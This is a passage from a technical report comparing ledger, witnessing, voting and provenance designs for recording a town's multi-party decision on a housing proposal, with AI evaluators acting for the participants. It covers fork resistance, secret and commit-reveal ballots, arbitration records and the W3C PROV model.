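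The number of required countersignatures determines how many witnesses must cheat to support a fork. If there are w witnesses and readers accept only states with q countersignatures, any two accepted states have at least 2q − w witnesses in common. With three witnesses and two required signatures, the overlap is one, so a single dishonest witness is enough. If all three signatures are required, all three witnesses would have to cheat, but one witness with a broken computer would hold up every new state. With five witnesses and four required signatures, new states can still be accepted when one witness is absent, and a fork needs three dishonest witnesses.

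Abak makes witnessing the highest of three assurance levels in AIREP. A record reaches AIREP-Core if its structure and hashes are valid, but a forger can meet that requirement by inventing a whole new chain. AIREP-Authenticated also requires a signature made with a key that the checker already accepts as the producer's. If someone steals the finance office's key in June and the checker revokes it, even the office's records from March fall back to Core, because the thief could have backdated a new record. AIREP-Witnessed also requires an independent party's signed statement of the log's latest hash and length, recent enough to satisfy the checker's policy. When the checker lacks the information to test a requirement, the record stays at the lower level.

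Even the top level depends on an honest witness. Abak points out that a witness can also equivocate, by signing conflicting states for different readers, and that AIREP alone would not reveal it. The remedies he lists are an independently audited transparency log, comparison between readers (called gossip), and comparison across several separately run witnesses.

Witnesses also can't notice an objection that the operator never added to any copy. To catch the omission, the council needs a receipt, and the town needs a rule for when no receipt arrives. For instance, an objection could count if it reaches any witness before the deadline.

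### One operator, watched from outside

In Certificate Transparency, the organisations that issue website certificates submit them to logs, each run by a single operator, and outsiders check the logs. SCITT extends this scheme to any signed statement. A participant signs its vote and sends it to the operator, called a transparency service. The service checks the signature and that the vote meets its registration policy, then adds the vote to the log and returns a receipt that anyone can verify offline. A Certificate Transparency log may first return a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, but a SCITT service must not release a receipt before registration, which suits objections with a deadline better.

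The registration policy must also be on the ledger, and the service must apply the most recently recorded version. The service must also give auditors enough information to repeat its checks. If it rejected the council's objection for lacking a signature, an auditor could see whether the policy in force at the time required one. Participants can send a hash when a statement is too sensitive to share, and can register the same statement with several services. If the council had a second receipt from a service that the housing office does not run, it would no longer depend on the office's server.

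SCITT leaves the town to decide how to detect forks, or conflicting copies of the ledger. Birkholz and colleagues let implementers choose between trusted hardware, agreement among several machines and cryptographic evidence. Receipts must support inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional. Since an operator who keeps two conflicting copies can issue valid inclusion proofs for both, the council should ask for consistency proofs and named witnesses before it relies on such a service.

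### A ledger the participants run together

The five participants could instead each run a copy of the ledger and add an entry only when enough of them agree. This is a permissioned ledger, meaning only approved members take part. Hyperledger Fabric, a widely used open-source example, has the closest built-in form of the two layers. Its private data collections let a subset of members keep data on their own machines, while everyone's copy of the ledger receives only hashes. The finance office could share contractors' prices with the independent reviewer this way. A collection can have a single member, making it much like a local log. Fabric's documentation recommends adding a salt to data that others could guess.

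A joint ledger still needs a way to settle the order of entries. For years Fabric's usual method was Raft, a protocol that tolerates crashed machines but assumes the working ones follow the rules. Fabric 3.0, released in 2024, added a method that also tolerates machines that break the rules. *CFT-Forensics* (2023) keeps crash-tolerant protocols such as Raft and adds evidence from which an auditor can identify a machine that broke the rules.

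Computer scientists call a fault Byzantine if the faulty machine may do anything at all, including telling different lies to different neighbours. To keep working correctly with f such machines, a group of n needs:

```
n ≥ 3f + 1
```

The bound follows from how groups of signers overlap. Up to f of the n machines may fail to respond, so the ledger can wait for at most n − f signatures. Any two groups of that size share at least n − 2f machines. Up to f of those may be faulty and sign two conflicting versions, so the overlap must contain at least f + 1 machines to guarantee that one is not faulty. That gives n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1. *Soteria* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which presents a system for managing consent to the use of personal data, describes the usual case of exactly 3f + 1 machines, where 2f + 1 must agree.

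Five participants therefore tolerate one arbitrary fault, the same as four, and tolerating two would take seven. A new ledger state needs four signatures, so the ledger stops if two of the five participants go silent. Two dishonest participants still cannot create a fork. That takes three, because any two groups of four have at least three members in common.

If the three yes voters in Proposal 17 (the housing office, the finance office and the reviewer) colluded, they could fork the ledger. They could collect the council's honest signature on a copy with the objection and the tenants' union's on a copy without it, provided the union had not yet heard of the objection. Lowering the requirement to three signatures would keep the ledger running with two participants absent, but one dishonest participant could then fork it. The signatures only confirm what the ledger contains, so the union can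 sign a ledger that records a majority decision it voted against.

### Hashes on a public blockchain

A public blockchain relies on a large, open group of machines that the participants don't control to order the entries. Soteria uses one for consent records. A company publishes only a hash of each sharing agreement and of each database query, and a court can later demand the full logs.

Soteria's "two-layer" ledger consists of two kinds of blockchain, with the company's private logs beneath them. A small group of chosen validators runs a side chain that records a new or withdrawn consent within seconds. The side chain then passes a Merkle root to the public Ethereum chain, which takes minutes. Fu and colleagues consider this fast enough for audits, since Californian law gave companies 45 days to answer a request. They claim that the two layers together provide consistency, availability and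 tolerance of network splits, which no single distributed database can guarantee at once. But each layer has only two of these properties, so during a network split the side chain may stop and the main chain may lag, and users have to choose which to rely on.

They tested two protocols for the side chain, using artificial transactions and machines on several continents. With four validators, Tendermint peaked at 490 transactions per second with a delay of 5 seconds, and Stellar at about 350 with a delay of 10 seconds. They had set the interval between blocks to 5 seconds, which probably accounts for much of the delay. With 64 validators, Tendermint's throughput began to fall once the machines received 250 transactions per second. Five bodies recording votes and hourly anchors would stay far below these limits.

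The public chain does not rule out equivocation by itself, because the housing office could keep two ledgers and publish the roots of both on the same blockchain. The participants have to agree to count only entries from one account, with each root linked to the one before. They also have to read the blockchain independently, because an arbiter who looks up the root on the housing office's website is still trusting the housing office.

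### Participants that check each other's logs

In *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), each machine keeps its own hash chain of the messages it sends and receives, and there is no global ledger. The sender attaches the signed entry number and chain value from its log to every message, and the recipient acknowledges the message with the same information from its own log. Neither side can then deny the message or invent one that never arrived.

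Recipients forward these signed values to the sender's witnesses, which are other machines in the system. Periodically, a witness takes the lowest- and highest-numbered values it holds and requires the sender to supply every log entry between them. If the sender has kept a single log, those entries form a chain that contains all the other values it has signed. A housing office that kept one log for the council and another for the arbiter could not produce such a chain.

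The witness then feeds the logged inputs into its own copy of the software and compares the results with the logged outputs. A mismatch, like a broken chain, exposes the machine, and any honest machine can verify the proof. A machine that fails to answer is only suspected, and the suspicion ends when it responds. As a result, no honest machine ever exposes another honest one. *Accountability and Reconfiguration* (2021) describes PeerReview as the first general add-on for accountability in any distributed protocol, but notes that some culprits may remain suspects forever. It also mentions Polygraph, a protocol that adds accountability to Byzantine agreement.

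PeerReview detects faults after they happen, whereas Byzantine agreement hides them from users as they happen, up to a limit. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2006) starts from this contrast. Detection can work with more dishonest participants because it needs only one honest party among a machine and its witnesses. If all five participants witnessed each other, a single honest one could still catch a fault that affected it.

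A log of messages cannot reveal every fault. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale, which the log cannot refute. An honest machine also cannot detect a fault that only the faulty machine's accomplices observed.

The method is a poor fit for the private evaluations because it relies on replay. Witnesses need the logged inputs, so a witness to the disability council's evaluator would have to read the medical statements. The software must also give the same output for the same input, and AI evaluators often don't. *AUDITA* points to a later system, CSAR, that logs random choices so that they can be replayed, but witnesses would still see the confidential inputs. For Proposal 17, mutual checking would suit the software that handles votes and deadlines, because the participants already share its inputs.

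In 2007, catching every instance of misbehaviour required a number of messages that grew with the square of the number of machines, and the experiments put the practical limit at hundreds of machines. Accepting a small chance of a miss made that growth logarithmic. If a tenth of 1,000 machines may be faulty, the strict version needs 100 witnesses for each machine. By the formula in *PeerReview*, five are enough if the operators accept a 1% risk that some machine has only faulty witnesses. Each signed value took 156 bytes, with a hash function and key length that engineers now consider too weak.

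Later designs reduced some of the overhead. *TNIC* (2025) rebuilds PeerReview on network cards that certify each message, so recipients no longer have to forward messages to the sender's witnesses, but everyone has to trust the cards. *CFT-Forensics* compares its storage and traffic with PeerReview's, with the witnesses switched off for fairness. It notes that even then, PeerReview's sender and recipient both log a full copy of every message, whatever protocol they are running. Quadratic growth is also common in agreement protocols. Fu and colleagues report that Tendermint's overhead per block grows quadratically, while the newer HotStuff's grows linearly as long as the leading machine is honest. The difference hardly matters with five participants.

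| Arrangement | Who must be honest | Who sees what | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, five witnesses, four signatures required | At least three witnesses, to prevent a fork | Readers see entries; witnesses need only hashes | One server and light checks; a receipt at once or after the next batch |
| Joint ledger of five | Four participants, to prevent forks and keep running | Members see entries, but only hashes of private data | Five servers; seconds per block |
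| Hashes on a public blockchain | Most of the chain's validators | Anyone sees hashes and times | A fee per anchor; minutes |
| Mutual checking | One party among each participant and its witnesses | Witnesses see the logs they check | More traffic with more witnesses; detection at the next audit |

For the town, the first two arrangements are more similar than they look. If an outside body runs the ledger and the five participants act as its witnesses, three parties would again have to cheat to create a fork, and nobody has to install agreement software. A joint ledger, however, keeps running when one member fails, and no single operator can hold back an objection.

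### How much everyone has to agree on

Engineers disagree about which events need a common order. Fu and colleagues argue for a full shared order. If a patient withdraws consent and a hospital reads her file on the same afternoon, a single sequence of events across all parties establishes which came first. They concede that an append-only log would be enough if nobody could revoke anything. Their main chain doesn't order events across different side chains, so a patient must revoke an agreement on the side chain that recorded it.

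Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025), in *JustAct*, object that the rules can be confidential. If a ledger that every party copies states that a company needs Pam's consent to process a file of cancer patients, readers can infer that Pam may have cancer. Rules and permissions may also change too often for everyone to keep up. In their framework, the parties reach consensus only on a small set of agreements that rarely change. They share all other policy statements peer to peer, with those who need them.

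Anyone who acts under JustAct must attach a justification made up of statements. These statements must form a valid policy, their authors must really have made them, and they must include an agreement currently in force. An auditor can check a justification without knowing all the other statements in the system. Esterhuyse and colleagues verified the framework's main properties with a proof-checking program and used it to reproduce scenarios from Brane, an existing system for processing medical data. With JustAct, the disability council could show an auditor that its members had consented to the use of their medical statements without the finance office ever learning that those consents exist.

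This scheme handles objections less well, because the person who acts chooses which statements to attach. A housing office that wanted to apply the original Proposal 17 could attach the three yes votes and leave out the objection. The town would have to prevent this in the common agreement, for example by making the result valid only with a statement from each participant that it has no objection pending. But then a participant could block a decision by not replying, and a deadline for replies would again raise the question of which event came first.

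*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a system that authorises the actions of AI agents and rejects a single global order. The system keeps a total order within each organisation or policy domain. Across chains of decisions it keeps only a causal order, in which an approval comes after the request it answers. Fatmi argues that investigators look into decisions within one domain at a time, and that a real-time order across all systems would be impractical. These claims rest on argument, and the paper's performance measurements come from a single computer, so they do not test how the system would perform across separate organisations.

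Causal order would be enough for most of the record of Proposal 17. The arbiter's ruling refers to the objection, and the objection refers to the text, so their sequence is clear without a clock. But the council may file its objection at the moment the housing office closes the vote, and neither entry refers to the other. The participants then have to agree on one sequence, and a total order within the record of Proposal 17 is enough for that. This order needs to include only the anchors of the private evaluations. Two proposals need a common order only if one can affect the other, for instance if Proposal 18 changes the voting rule while Proposal 17 is still open.

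## Recording votes, objections and the resolution of conflicts

If the participants agree on the order of entries in the shared ledger, a reader can tell whether the disability council filed its objection to Proposal 17 before voting closed. To work out what the participants decided, the reader also needs to know who could vote, which text they were voting on, which voting rule applied, and what the arbiter did about the objection. If the ledger lacks any of this, the reader has to trust someone's announcement of the result.

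### The entries for Proposal 17

The table gives the record of Proposal 17 in order, without the routine anchors. It assumes that the town's rules require at least four of the five participants to take part and allow 14 days for an appeal to a tribunal.

| Entry | Author | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Voting rule | All five participants | Full text of version 4, its hash, the date it takes effect |
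| 2. Roll | All five participants | Public keys of the five voters and the arbiter; the arbiter's powers |
| 3. Proposal | Housing office | Full text and its hash |
| 4. Opening | Housing office | Hashes of the proposal and the rule; deadline of 5 p.m. on 4 March |
| 5. Rights objection | Disability council | The right at stake, the clause of the rule, a commitment to the test results |
| 6–10. Votes | Each participant | Yes from the housing office, finance office and reviewer; no from the tenants' union and disability council |
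| 11. Tally | Housing office | 3 yes, 2 no, no abstentions, one open objection; referred to the arbiter |
| 12. Ruling | Arbiter | The objection it answers, her reasons, the hash of the amended text |
| 13. Amended text | Arbiter | Full text |
| 14. Closing | Housing office | No appeal by the deadline; the amended text takes effect |

Each vote is a small signed record. The finance office's vote looks like this, with the hashes shortened:

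```
proposal      17, hash 5c1e...
rule          version 4, hash a90b...
voter         finance office
choice        yes
local entry   commitment 77d2..., anchored 3 March, 14:00
ledger seen   root e41f...
time          3 March, 14:05
signature     finance office, key 2
```

The hash of the proposal stops anyone from attaching this yes vote to another text, and the hash of the rule shows which rule the office thought it was voting under. The commitment points to the line in the local log where the director approved the vote. An auditor who later opens that line can check whether the sender had permission.

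The ledger's software should check these links when a vote arrives, because a ledger can accept a record whose links lead nowhere. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the systems AI agents use to pay each other, tested a public registry with eight records. The registry accepted all eight, including seven whose links to outside evidence were missing or inconsistent.

### Recomputing the result

Anyone with a copy of the ledger can repeat the count:

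1. Hash the texts in entries 1 and 3 and compare the results with the hashes in entry 4.
2. Check each vote's signature against the roll, and its proposal, rule and time against entry 4. Discard votes that fail. If a participant voted twice, count its last vote before the deadline.
3. Count the rest. Three yes votes and two no votes satisfy the quorum of four and give a majority.
4. Look for objections. Entry 5 arrived in time, has a valid signature and names a right that version 4 protects, and the council has not withdrawn it.
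5. Apply version 4, under which an open rights objection suspends the majority and sends the proposal to the arbiter.
6. Check that the arbiter's key signed entry 12, that the ruling answers entry 5 and stays within her powers, and that entry 13 matches the hash in the ruling.
7. Check that no appeal arrived within 14 days.

The amended text therefore takes effect. The housing office's tally in entry 11 is only a convenience, and anyone who repeats the count will notice an error.

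A reader can confirm that the arbiter had the power to amend the text, but cannot recompute her ruling, because the minimum rank for broken lifts cannot be calculated from the five votes. Her published reasons are the only explanation of the final text, so the town should not accept a ruling without them.

Step 4 checks only the form of the objection. If the housing office could dismiss it as unfounded, the office would be deciding a dispute that belongs to the arbiter. But a formal check lets any participant suspend any majority by ticking a box. The coordination experiment by de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz took a middle course by counting an objection only if it named a concrete technical defect and pointed to where others could verify it. The council's objection would probably pass that test, since it names the lift fault and commits to the test results.

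Abstentions need their own entries. Suppose two participants vote yes, one votes no and two abstain. The proposal passes if the rule requires a majority of votes cast, but fails if it requires a majority of all five participants. If the two had stayed silent instead, only three participants would have taken part, and the vote would have failed under any quorum above three.

An AI evaluator can also fail to answer. When *SoK* asked language models to grade answers, GLM-5.3 gave no usable decision in 39 cases. In 38 of them, it had used up its limit of 1,024 tokens, the word fragments these models read and write. A participant can still vote when its evaluator fails. If the participant doesn't vote, the ledger should record the evaluator's failure rather than an abstention, which would suggest that the participant had weighed the proposal and chosen neither side.

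### The same votes under another rule

Suppose that until February the town used version 3 of its voting rule, a plain majority vote. Participants could record an objection, but it did not affect the result.

| | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 3–2 in favour | 3–2 in favour |
| Rights objection | Stays on file | Suspends the majority |
| Result | Original text adopted | Referred; arbiter approves the amended text |

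The votes alone therefore do not determine the outcome. If the ledger held only the votes and the objection, the housing office could claim that the original text had passed, and the disability council could use the same valid signatures to claim that it had not.

Entry 4 resolves this by recording the rule in force when voting opened. The town also needs to say in advance that this version governs the vote to the end, or a majority could change the rule halfway through. Someone could edit the text behind a version number, so entry 4 and every vote also carry the hash of the rule. If two participants had signed version 3 and three had signed version 4, the count should stop, because some of them might have voted differently if they had known that an objection could suspend the result.

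A program that counts votes can also depart from the written rule. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system in which AI agents vote on rules that then run as programs on a blockchain. Before a rule takes effect, an automatic check compares each parameter in the program with the approved proposal and rejects any mismatch. This check would catch a quorum of three where the participants had approved four, but not a flaw in the template the system uses to build the program.

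The experiment by de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz is the closest evidence of how much a rule can matter. Three of their evaluators ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4. All six technical designs had already met the same basic requirements.

| Rule | Designs accepted |
|---|---|
| Any evaluator can veto | 0 of 6 |
| Average score of at least 0.6 | 6 of 6 |
| Compromise rule, version 1 | 2 of 6 |
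| Compromise rule, version 2 | 3 of 6 |

Under the averaging rule, a design that scored 0.8 with five evaluators and 0 with the sixth would average 0.67 and pass.

It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the rules. The paper defines each evaluator's judgements as fixed, but its procedure includes producing them in every run. If the models judged the designs afresh each time, chance variation in their answers could explain part of the gap. The evaluators also designed the compromise rule after seeing the veto rule reject everything, with instructions to accept more, so the rise from zero to two was to be expected. The experiment had no human participants and no one trying to manipulate it, and it did not measure whether the accepted designs were good.

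The experiment's record-keeping is more directly useful to the town. Each decision had to include the name and version of the rule, every evaluator's assessment and an explanation that an outsider could review. Changing the rule required approval from four of the six evaluators, and five approved. The experimenters also required a written account of which parameters changed, and kept the rule's old version so they could return to it.

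The compromise rule is harder to audit than the town's rule because it compares designs with each other. It rejects a design if another one scores at least as well with every evaluator and better with at least one, or if any evaluator scores it too far below their favourite. A reader needs the scores of all six designs to recompute one decision. Versions 3 and 4 of the town's rule use only votes and objections, so participants can keep their scores private.

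*SoK* found a trade-off between committee rules in a simpler setting, where a committee of small language models had to approve an answer unanimously. With two models, the committee approved 17 answers that people had scored below the pass mark. Adding a third model reduced this to 13, but the committee then withheld approval from more answers that deserved it and more often failed to reach a usable decision.

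The town could estimate such effects before adopting a new rule. *ClinGuard*, the framework for coordinating clinical care, requires staff to rerun stored cases whenever a policy changes and to examine the actions that the change would newly allow or block. The town could rerun last year's votes under version 4 to see which majorities would have gone to the arbiter. The resulting count would probably be too low, because objections had no effect under version 3 and participants therefore had little reason to file them.

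### Agent protocols have no standard ballot

The five evaluators may come from different makers, so the town might hope to use an existing protocol, a common format for messages between AI agents. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compares five such protocols against six requirements: membership, deliberation, voting, preservation of dissent, escalation to a human, and audit. The protocols are MCP, which connects agents to tools; A2A, through which agents delegate tasks to each other; ACP, which handles structured messages; ANP, which handles routing; and ERC-8004, which handles public registries of agents' identity and reputation.

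None of the 30 combinations of protocol and requirement was rated as fully supported, while six were rated as partial and 24 as absent. All five protocols lacked voting, preservation of dissent and escalation to a human. The partial ratings covered features such as A2A's public descriptions of agents, which let one agent find another but do not define who belongs to a group.

The ratings cover only what each specification defined in June 2026. The town could still send its votes as ordinary content inside A2A messages, but other programs would deliver them without being able to check a vote against the roll. Anyone can also define extensions to A2A. Kang and Diponegoro found none for governance, but expected the gap to narrow within 6 to 12 months. They acknowledged that "partial" is a judgement and that their requirements come from Western sources such as parliamentary procedure.

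Their sample messages show what a ballot format might contain, but the town would need to change them. The sample vote has fields for the claim, the round, the voter and a position on a continuous scale, but none for the rule version, so it would not settle the dispute over versions 3 and 4. The sample audit entry uses a message authentication code instead of a digital signature. Anyone who can check such a code can also forge it, so the housing office could not use one to prove to a tribunal how the finance office voted.

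The sample also sends a decision to a human when the evaluators' average confidence falls below 0.6. This rule would not refer Proposal 17 if all five evaluators were confident, even though one of them had found that wheelchair users would wait longer. A rights objection has to trigger the referral regardless of the average.

### Open, sealed and secret votes

A ledger can record that a participant voted, how it voted and why, and the town can publish any of these without the others. The quorum depends only on who took part, and the tally requires at least the total of yes and no votes. Reasons don't affect the count, but without them readers may misunderstand it. The disability council's objection explains its no vote. The tenants' union also voted no, perhaps for an unrelated reason, which the ledger will not show unless the union publishes it.

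Open votes are the simplest to record and check, but they let late voters react to earlier votes. If the count is 2–2 and only the finance office has yet to vote, everyone knows which office to pressure.

A commit-then-reveal vote removes this opportunity. Before the deadline, each participant publishes a commitment to its choice:

```
c = H(salt ‖ voter ‖ proposal ‖ choice)
```

After the deadline, each participant publishes its salt and choice, and everyone recomputes the hash. The hashed data must include the voter's name. Otherwise, the tenants' union could publish a copy of the council's commitment, wait for the council to reveal its salt and choice, and then publish the same values. This would let the union vote the same way as the council without knowing the council's choice in advance.

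The weakness is in the second stage. If the finance office has committed to yes and the other four revealed votes are tied 2–2, the office can't change its vote to no, but it can refuse to reveal it, leaving the proposal without a majority. Counting an unrevealed vote as a no or an abstention doesn't prevent this. The town could instead require each participant to encrypt its salt and choice so that several trustees together can decrypt them if the participant won't reveal them. In Kang and Diponegoro's sample vote, the votes stay sealed until everyone has voted, so one absent participant could keep them all sealed indefinitely unless there is a fixed deadline.

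A secret ballot hides individual choices permanently. Helios, a web-based voting system that Ben Adida published in 2008, combines secrecy with a count that anyone can check. Later versions add up the votes while they are still encrypted. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. The public key is h = g^x, where g is a publicly known number, x is the secret key, and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. To encrypt a vote v, the voter's computer picks a random number r and calculates a pair:

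```
ballot  = (g^r, g^v · h^r)
```

Multiplying the five ballots together adds up the exponents:

```
product = (g^R, g^V · h^R)
```

R is the sum of the five random numbers and V is the number of yes votes. Several trustees each hold a part of x, and together they can remove h^R and obtain g^V. Since V lies between 0 and 5, anyone can find it by comparing g^V with g^0 through g^5. For Proposal 17 the match is g^3, so there were three yes votes, counted without anyone decrypting an individual ballot.

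Each ballot includes a mathematical proof that the encrypted vote v is either 0 or 1, without revealing which. Otherwise a participant could encrypt a 5 and cast five votes. The trustees also publish a proof that they decrypted the total correctly. To test her computer, a voter can have it reveal the random number behind an encrypted ballot and check the calculation. The system then discards that ballot and she makes a new one. Because the computer's software has no way to predict which ballots she will test, any tampering could be detected.

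Votes are hard to keep secret with only five voters. A 5–0 result reveals every vote. After a 3–2 result, the three participants who voted yes can share their votes and work out that the other two voted no. If the other two had split, making the result 4–1, the three would know only that one of those two had voted yes.

Copying a ballot could remove even that uncertainty. Véronique Cortier and Ben Smyth showed in 2011 that Helios at that time let one voter submit a copy of another's encrypted ballot. If the housing office copied the union's ballot, and the finance office and reviewer told it their votes, it could subtract those two votes from the total, leaving twice the union's vote plus the council's. Each possible result, from 0 to 3, corresponds to only one pair of votes. Rejecting copied ballots prevents this attack, but not the inferences from a small total.

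Helios also can't protect a voter from someone watching over her shoulder, and Adida recommended it for elections with little risk of coercion, such as those of clubs and student governments.

| Method | Visible before the deadline | Visible afterwards | Can members check their delegate's vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open vote | Each vote as it arrives | Every vote | Yes |
| Commit, then reveal | Who has committed | Every revealed vote | Yes, once revealed |
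| Secret ballot | Who has voted | The total | No |

Whether votes should be secret or open depends on whom the voter represents. A tenant voting for herself owes nobody an explanation, and secrecy protects her from a landlord who might hold her vote against her. The union's delegate votes on behalf of its members, who need to know whether he followed their instructions. But delegates can come under pressure too. If the disability council depends on a grant from the town, an open vote against the housing office could cost it money.

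For Proposal 17, commit-then-reveal seems the best compromise. It prevents pressure based on a running count, and members can still see how their delegate voted. It doesn't protect against retaliation afterwards, which the town would have to prevent by other means, such as fixing the council's grant for several years. The union can also hold a secret ballot among its members before instructing its delegate. With several hundred voters, the total would reveal far less about how each person voted.

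Open ballots also make it possible to look for voting blocs. Ruan and Zhang ask each agent to rank all the options, and they flag pairs of agents whose rankings are suspiciously alike. They measure similarity with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. With 20 options, identical rankings are more than six standard deviations from the value expected by chance, but with five options they are only about 2.4 standard deviations from it. In a yes-or-no vote, two independent voters who each choose at random agree half the time. The matching votes of the housing and finance offices on Proposal 17 are therefore no evidence that they colluded.

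### What the arbiter's ruling has to contain

A participant in a yes-or-no ballot cannot say that it would accept a corrected text. *ClinGuard* uses four verdicts to check actions proposed by an AI assistant, such as sending a patient's referral to a nursing home. It approves the action, asks for a revision if something is missing, vetoes the action if a policy prohibits it, or escalates it to a named person. If the town's ballot had included "revise" with a stated condition, the disability council could have asked for the minimum rank for lift faults, and the participants might have agreed to it without an arbiter. The town would then have needed a rule for handling such votes, such as holding a second vote on the revised text.

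The framework's decision record also lists the policies applied, the alternatives rejected with a reason code for each, and the people who had to sign off. The town could ask its arbiter to record the same things in her ruling, including why she set a minimum rank for lift faults rather than restoring the separate disability points.

ClinGuard's checks stop at the first failure, so the record does not show whether a proposal would also have failed a later check. The town should record every objection, even after the first has suspended the vote. Otherwise the arbiter might solve the lift problem and approve a text with another defect that nobody had told her about.

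Wu and colleagues, who designed ClinGuard, tested its checks by damaging proposals in five ways, such as citing an invented policy or using out-of-date patient information. The checks caught 91.1% of 1,000 damaged proposals based on synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 based on hospital records. In the synthetic set, they caught only 56.5% of missing-document faults, partly because the undamaged proposals also lacked a required document. The designers derived the faults from the checks themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how well the checks catch errors that arise naturally. No proposal in the tests reached approval, and the system has not yet coordinated live care.

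A ruling also depends on who made it. In AgentCity, Ruan and Zhang give final authority to a panel of people who can freeze an agent, change the basic rules or impose penalties. At least five must take part, and Ruan and Zhang recommend seven. Nobody with a link to an agent in the dispute may sit on the panel, and no member may be the sole approver of more than two consecutive decisions of the same type. For Proposal 17, a reader can check the roll to confirm that the arbiter's key does not belong to any voter. The arbiter has to declare whether she once worked for the housing office, and a false declaration would still carry a valid signature.

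Panel members in AgentCity also deposit money that they lose if their colleagues remove them for misconduct. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough members would cost 67–80% of the value at stake, and conclude that bribery would be irrational. But this holds only if the briber stands to gain less than the bribe, and a briber who could capture the whole value would still make a profit.

AgentCity offers no evidence yet on how well human rulings work. The April 2026 version describes its main experiments as in progress, after small pilots with five agents. In the planned experiments, a program with fixed decision rules replaces the human panel. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that this will probably make the rulings more consistent than those of real people.

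An appeal needs the same fields as the original referral: the ruling it challenges, the ground, the time and the appellant's signature. Entry 14 records that no appeal arrived, but the housing office wrote that entry and may be wrong. If the disability council appealed in time, its receipt from the ledger would disprove the entry.

### Keeping dissent and linking it to changes

Some dissenting votes do not lead to a referral. The tenants' union voted against Proposal 17 but filed no objection, so its view had no effect under version 4. The union may still want its reasons on record in case the new formula causes the problems it feared. A summary containing only "amended text adopted" would omit those reasons and the fact that two of the five voted no.

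Kang and Diponegoro therefore treat preserving dissent as a requirement separate from voting. Their sample record stores the dissenter's position and reasons and attaches both to the final decision. AgentCity is designed to protect minority views earlier, by keeping minority proposals on the ballot after the discussion. Ruan and Zhang predict that at least 30% of dissenting proposals will reach the ballot and receive more than 10% of first preferences, but they have not yet reported a result.

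Keeping the objection on file won't help the disability council if a software update removes the minimum rank for lift faults two years later. The Participation Ledger that Mushkani proposes addresses this by linking a contribution to the change made in response, and the change to a test that others can repeat. For Proposal 17 the links would look like this:

```
objection (entry 5)
  → change:  minimum rank for access faults (entry 13)
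  → test:    a wheelchair user reports a broken lift;
             the request must get at least the minimum rank
  → run:     ranking software 8.0, passed
  → run:     ranking software 8.1, failed
```

The housing office would repeat the test before each release and record the result. When version 8.1 fails, the council could issue a Capability Voucher without waiting for tenants to complain. This is Mushkani's term for a request to pause a function until it passes the test again. The voucher is binding only if the housing office has agreed to honour it, for instance in the town's rules or in its contract with the software supplier.

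The links record what the software's maintainers say they changed in response to an objection, but don't prove that the objection caused the change. They would still give an outsider more information than most projects do now, judging by Mushkani's study of the public documents of four participatory AI projects in urban planning. He looked for five kinds of information and coded each as reported, partial (mentioned without enough detail for an audit) or not specified.

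| Information | Reported | Partial | Not specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| How participants were recruited | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Roles of participants and intermediaries | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Consent and privacy | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Payment | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Links from contributions to changes | 0 | 3 | 1 |

None of the four projects fully documented how particular contributions led to particular changes. Mushkani rated one of them only "partial" even though it had collected more than 42,000 annotations. The projects may have kept better records privately, since he used only their documents and coded ambiguous statements as not specified. Four projects from one field are also weak evidence of how common the gap is elsewhere. He has checked that sample entries fit the ledger's data format, but no public body has yet used the ledger over a long period.

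## Describing a decision in the W3C PROV model

The arrows from the disability council's objection to the later software tests follow no standard, so a program written elsewhere could not interpret them. PROV provides links with published definitions to replace such arrows. If the town uses these links, a tribunal's software can read the record of Proposal 17 without being adapted to a private format.

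The W3C published twelve PROV documents on 30 April 2013. According to Dublin Core, which maintains a vocabulary for describing documents, they grew out of a W3C group that collected use cases in 2009 and 2010. Four of the twelve are Recommendations, the W3C's term for finished standards. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines the concepts and relations. *PROV-N* (W3C, 2013) provides a compact notation for human readers, and *PROV-O* (W3C, 2013) expresses the same concepts in RDF, a format that stores facts as links between web addresses. *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (Cheney, Missier and colleagues, 2013) lists the conditions a consistent record must meet. Existing software, such as the Python library prov, implements the model.

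### Entities, activities and agents

An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects. It can be physical, digital or conceptual, so the text of Proposal 17, the finance office's vote and the voting rule are all entities. An activity, such as an evaluation or a vote count, happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. PROV defines agent types for people, organisations and software, which cover the arbiter, the finance office and its AI evaluator. An agent can also be an entity, so the town can record where an evaluator came from.

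Because an entity has "fixed aspects", PROV can describe a thing that changes as more than one entity. In Moreau and Missier's example, someone drives a car from Boston to Cambridge. "Car in Boston" and "car in Cambridge" can be two entities, and the drive uses the first and generates the second. Likewise, the original and amended texts of Proposal 17 are two entities, and the arbiter's work uses the original and generates the amended text.

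The table shows the main relations, each with a line from Proposal 17 in PROV-N. A dash marks an omitted detail, such as the time.

| Relation | Line from Proposal 17 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | `wasGeneratedBy(objection, drafting, -)` | Drafting produced the objection |
| Use | `used(drafting, test-results, -)` | Drafting made use of the test results |
| Derivation | `wasDerivedFrom(objection, test-results)` | The test results shaped the objection |
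| Attribution | `wasAttributedTo(objection, council)` | The disability council bears responsibility for the objection |
| Association with a plan | `wasAssociatedWith(count, housing-office, rule-4)` | The housing office was responsible for the count and relied on version 4 of the rule |
| Delegation | `actedOnBehalfOf(evaluator-d, council, lift-test)` | The evaluator ran the lift test for the council |
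| Communication | `wasInformedBy(arbitration, count)` | The arbitration used something that the count produced |
| Start | `wasStartedBy(arbitration, objection, -, -)` | The objection triggered the arbitration |
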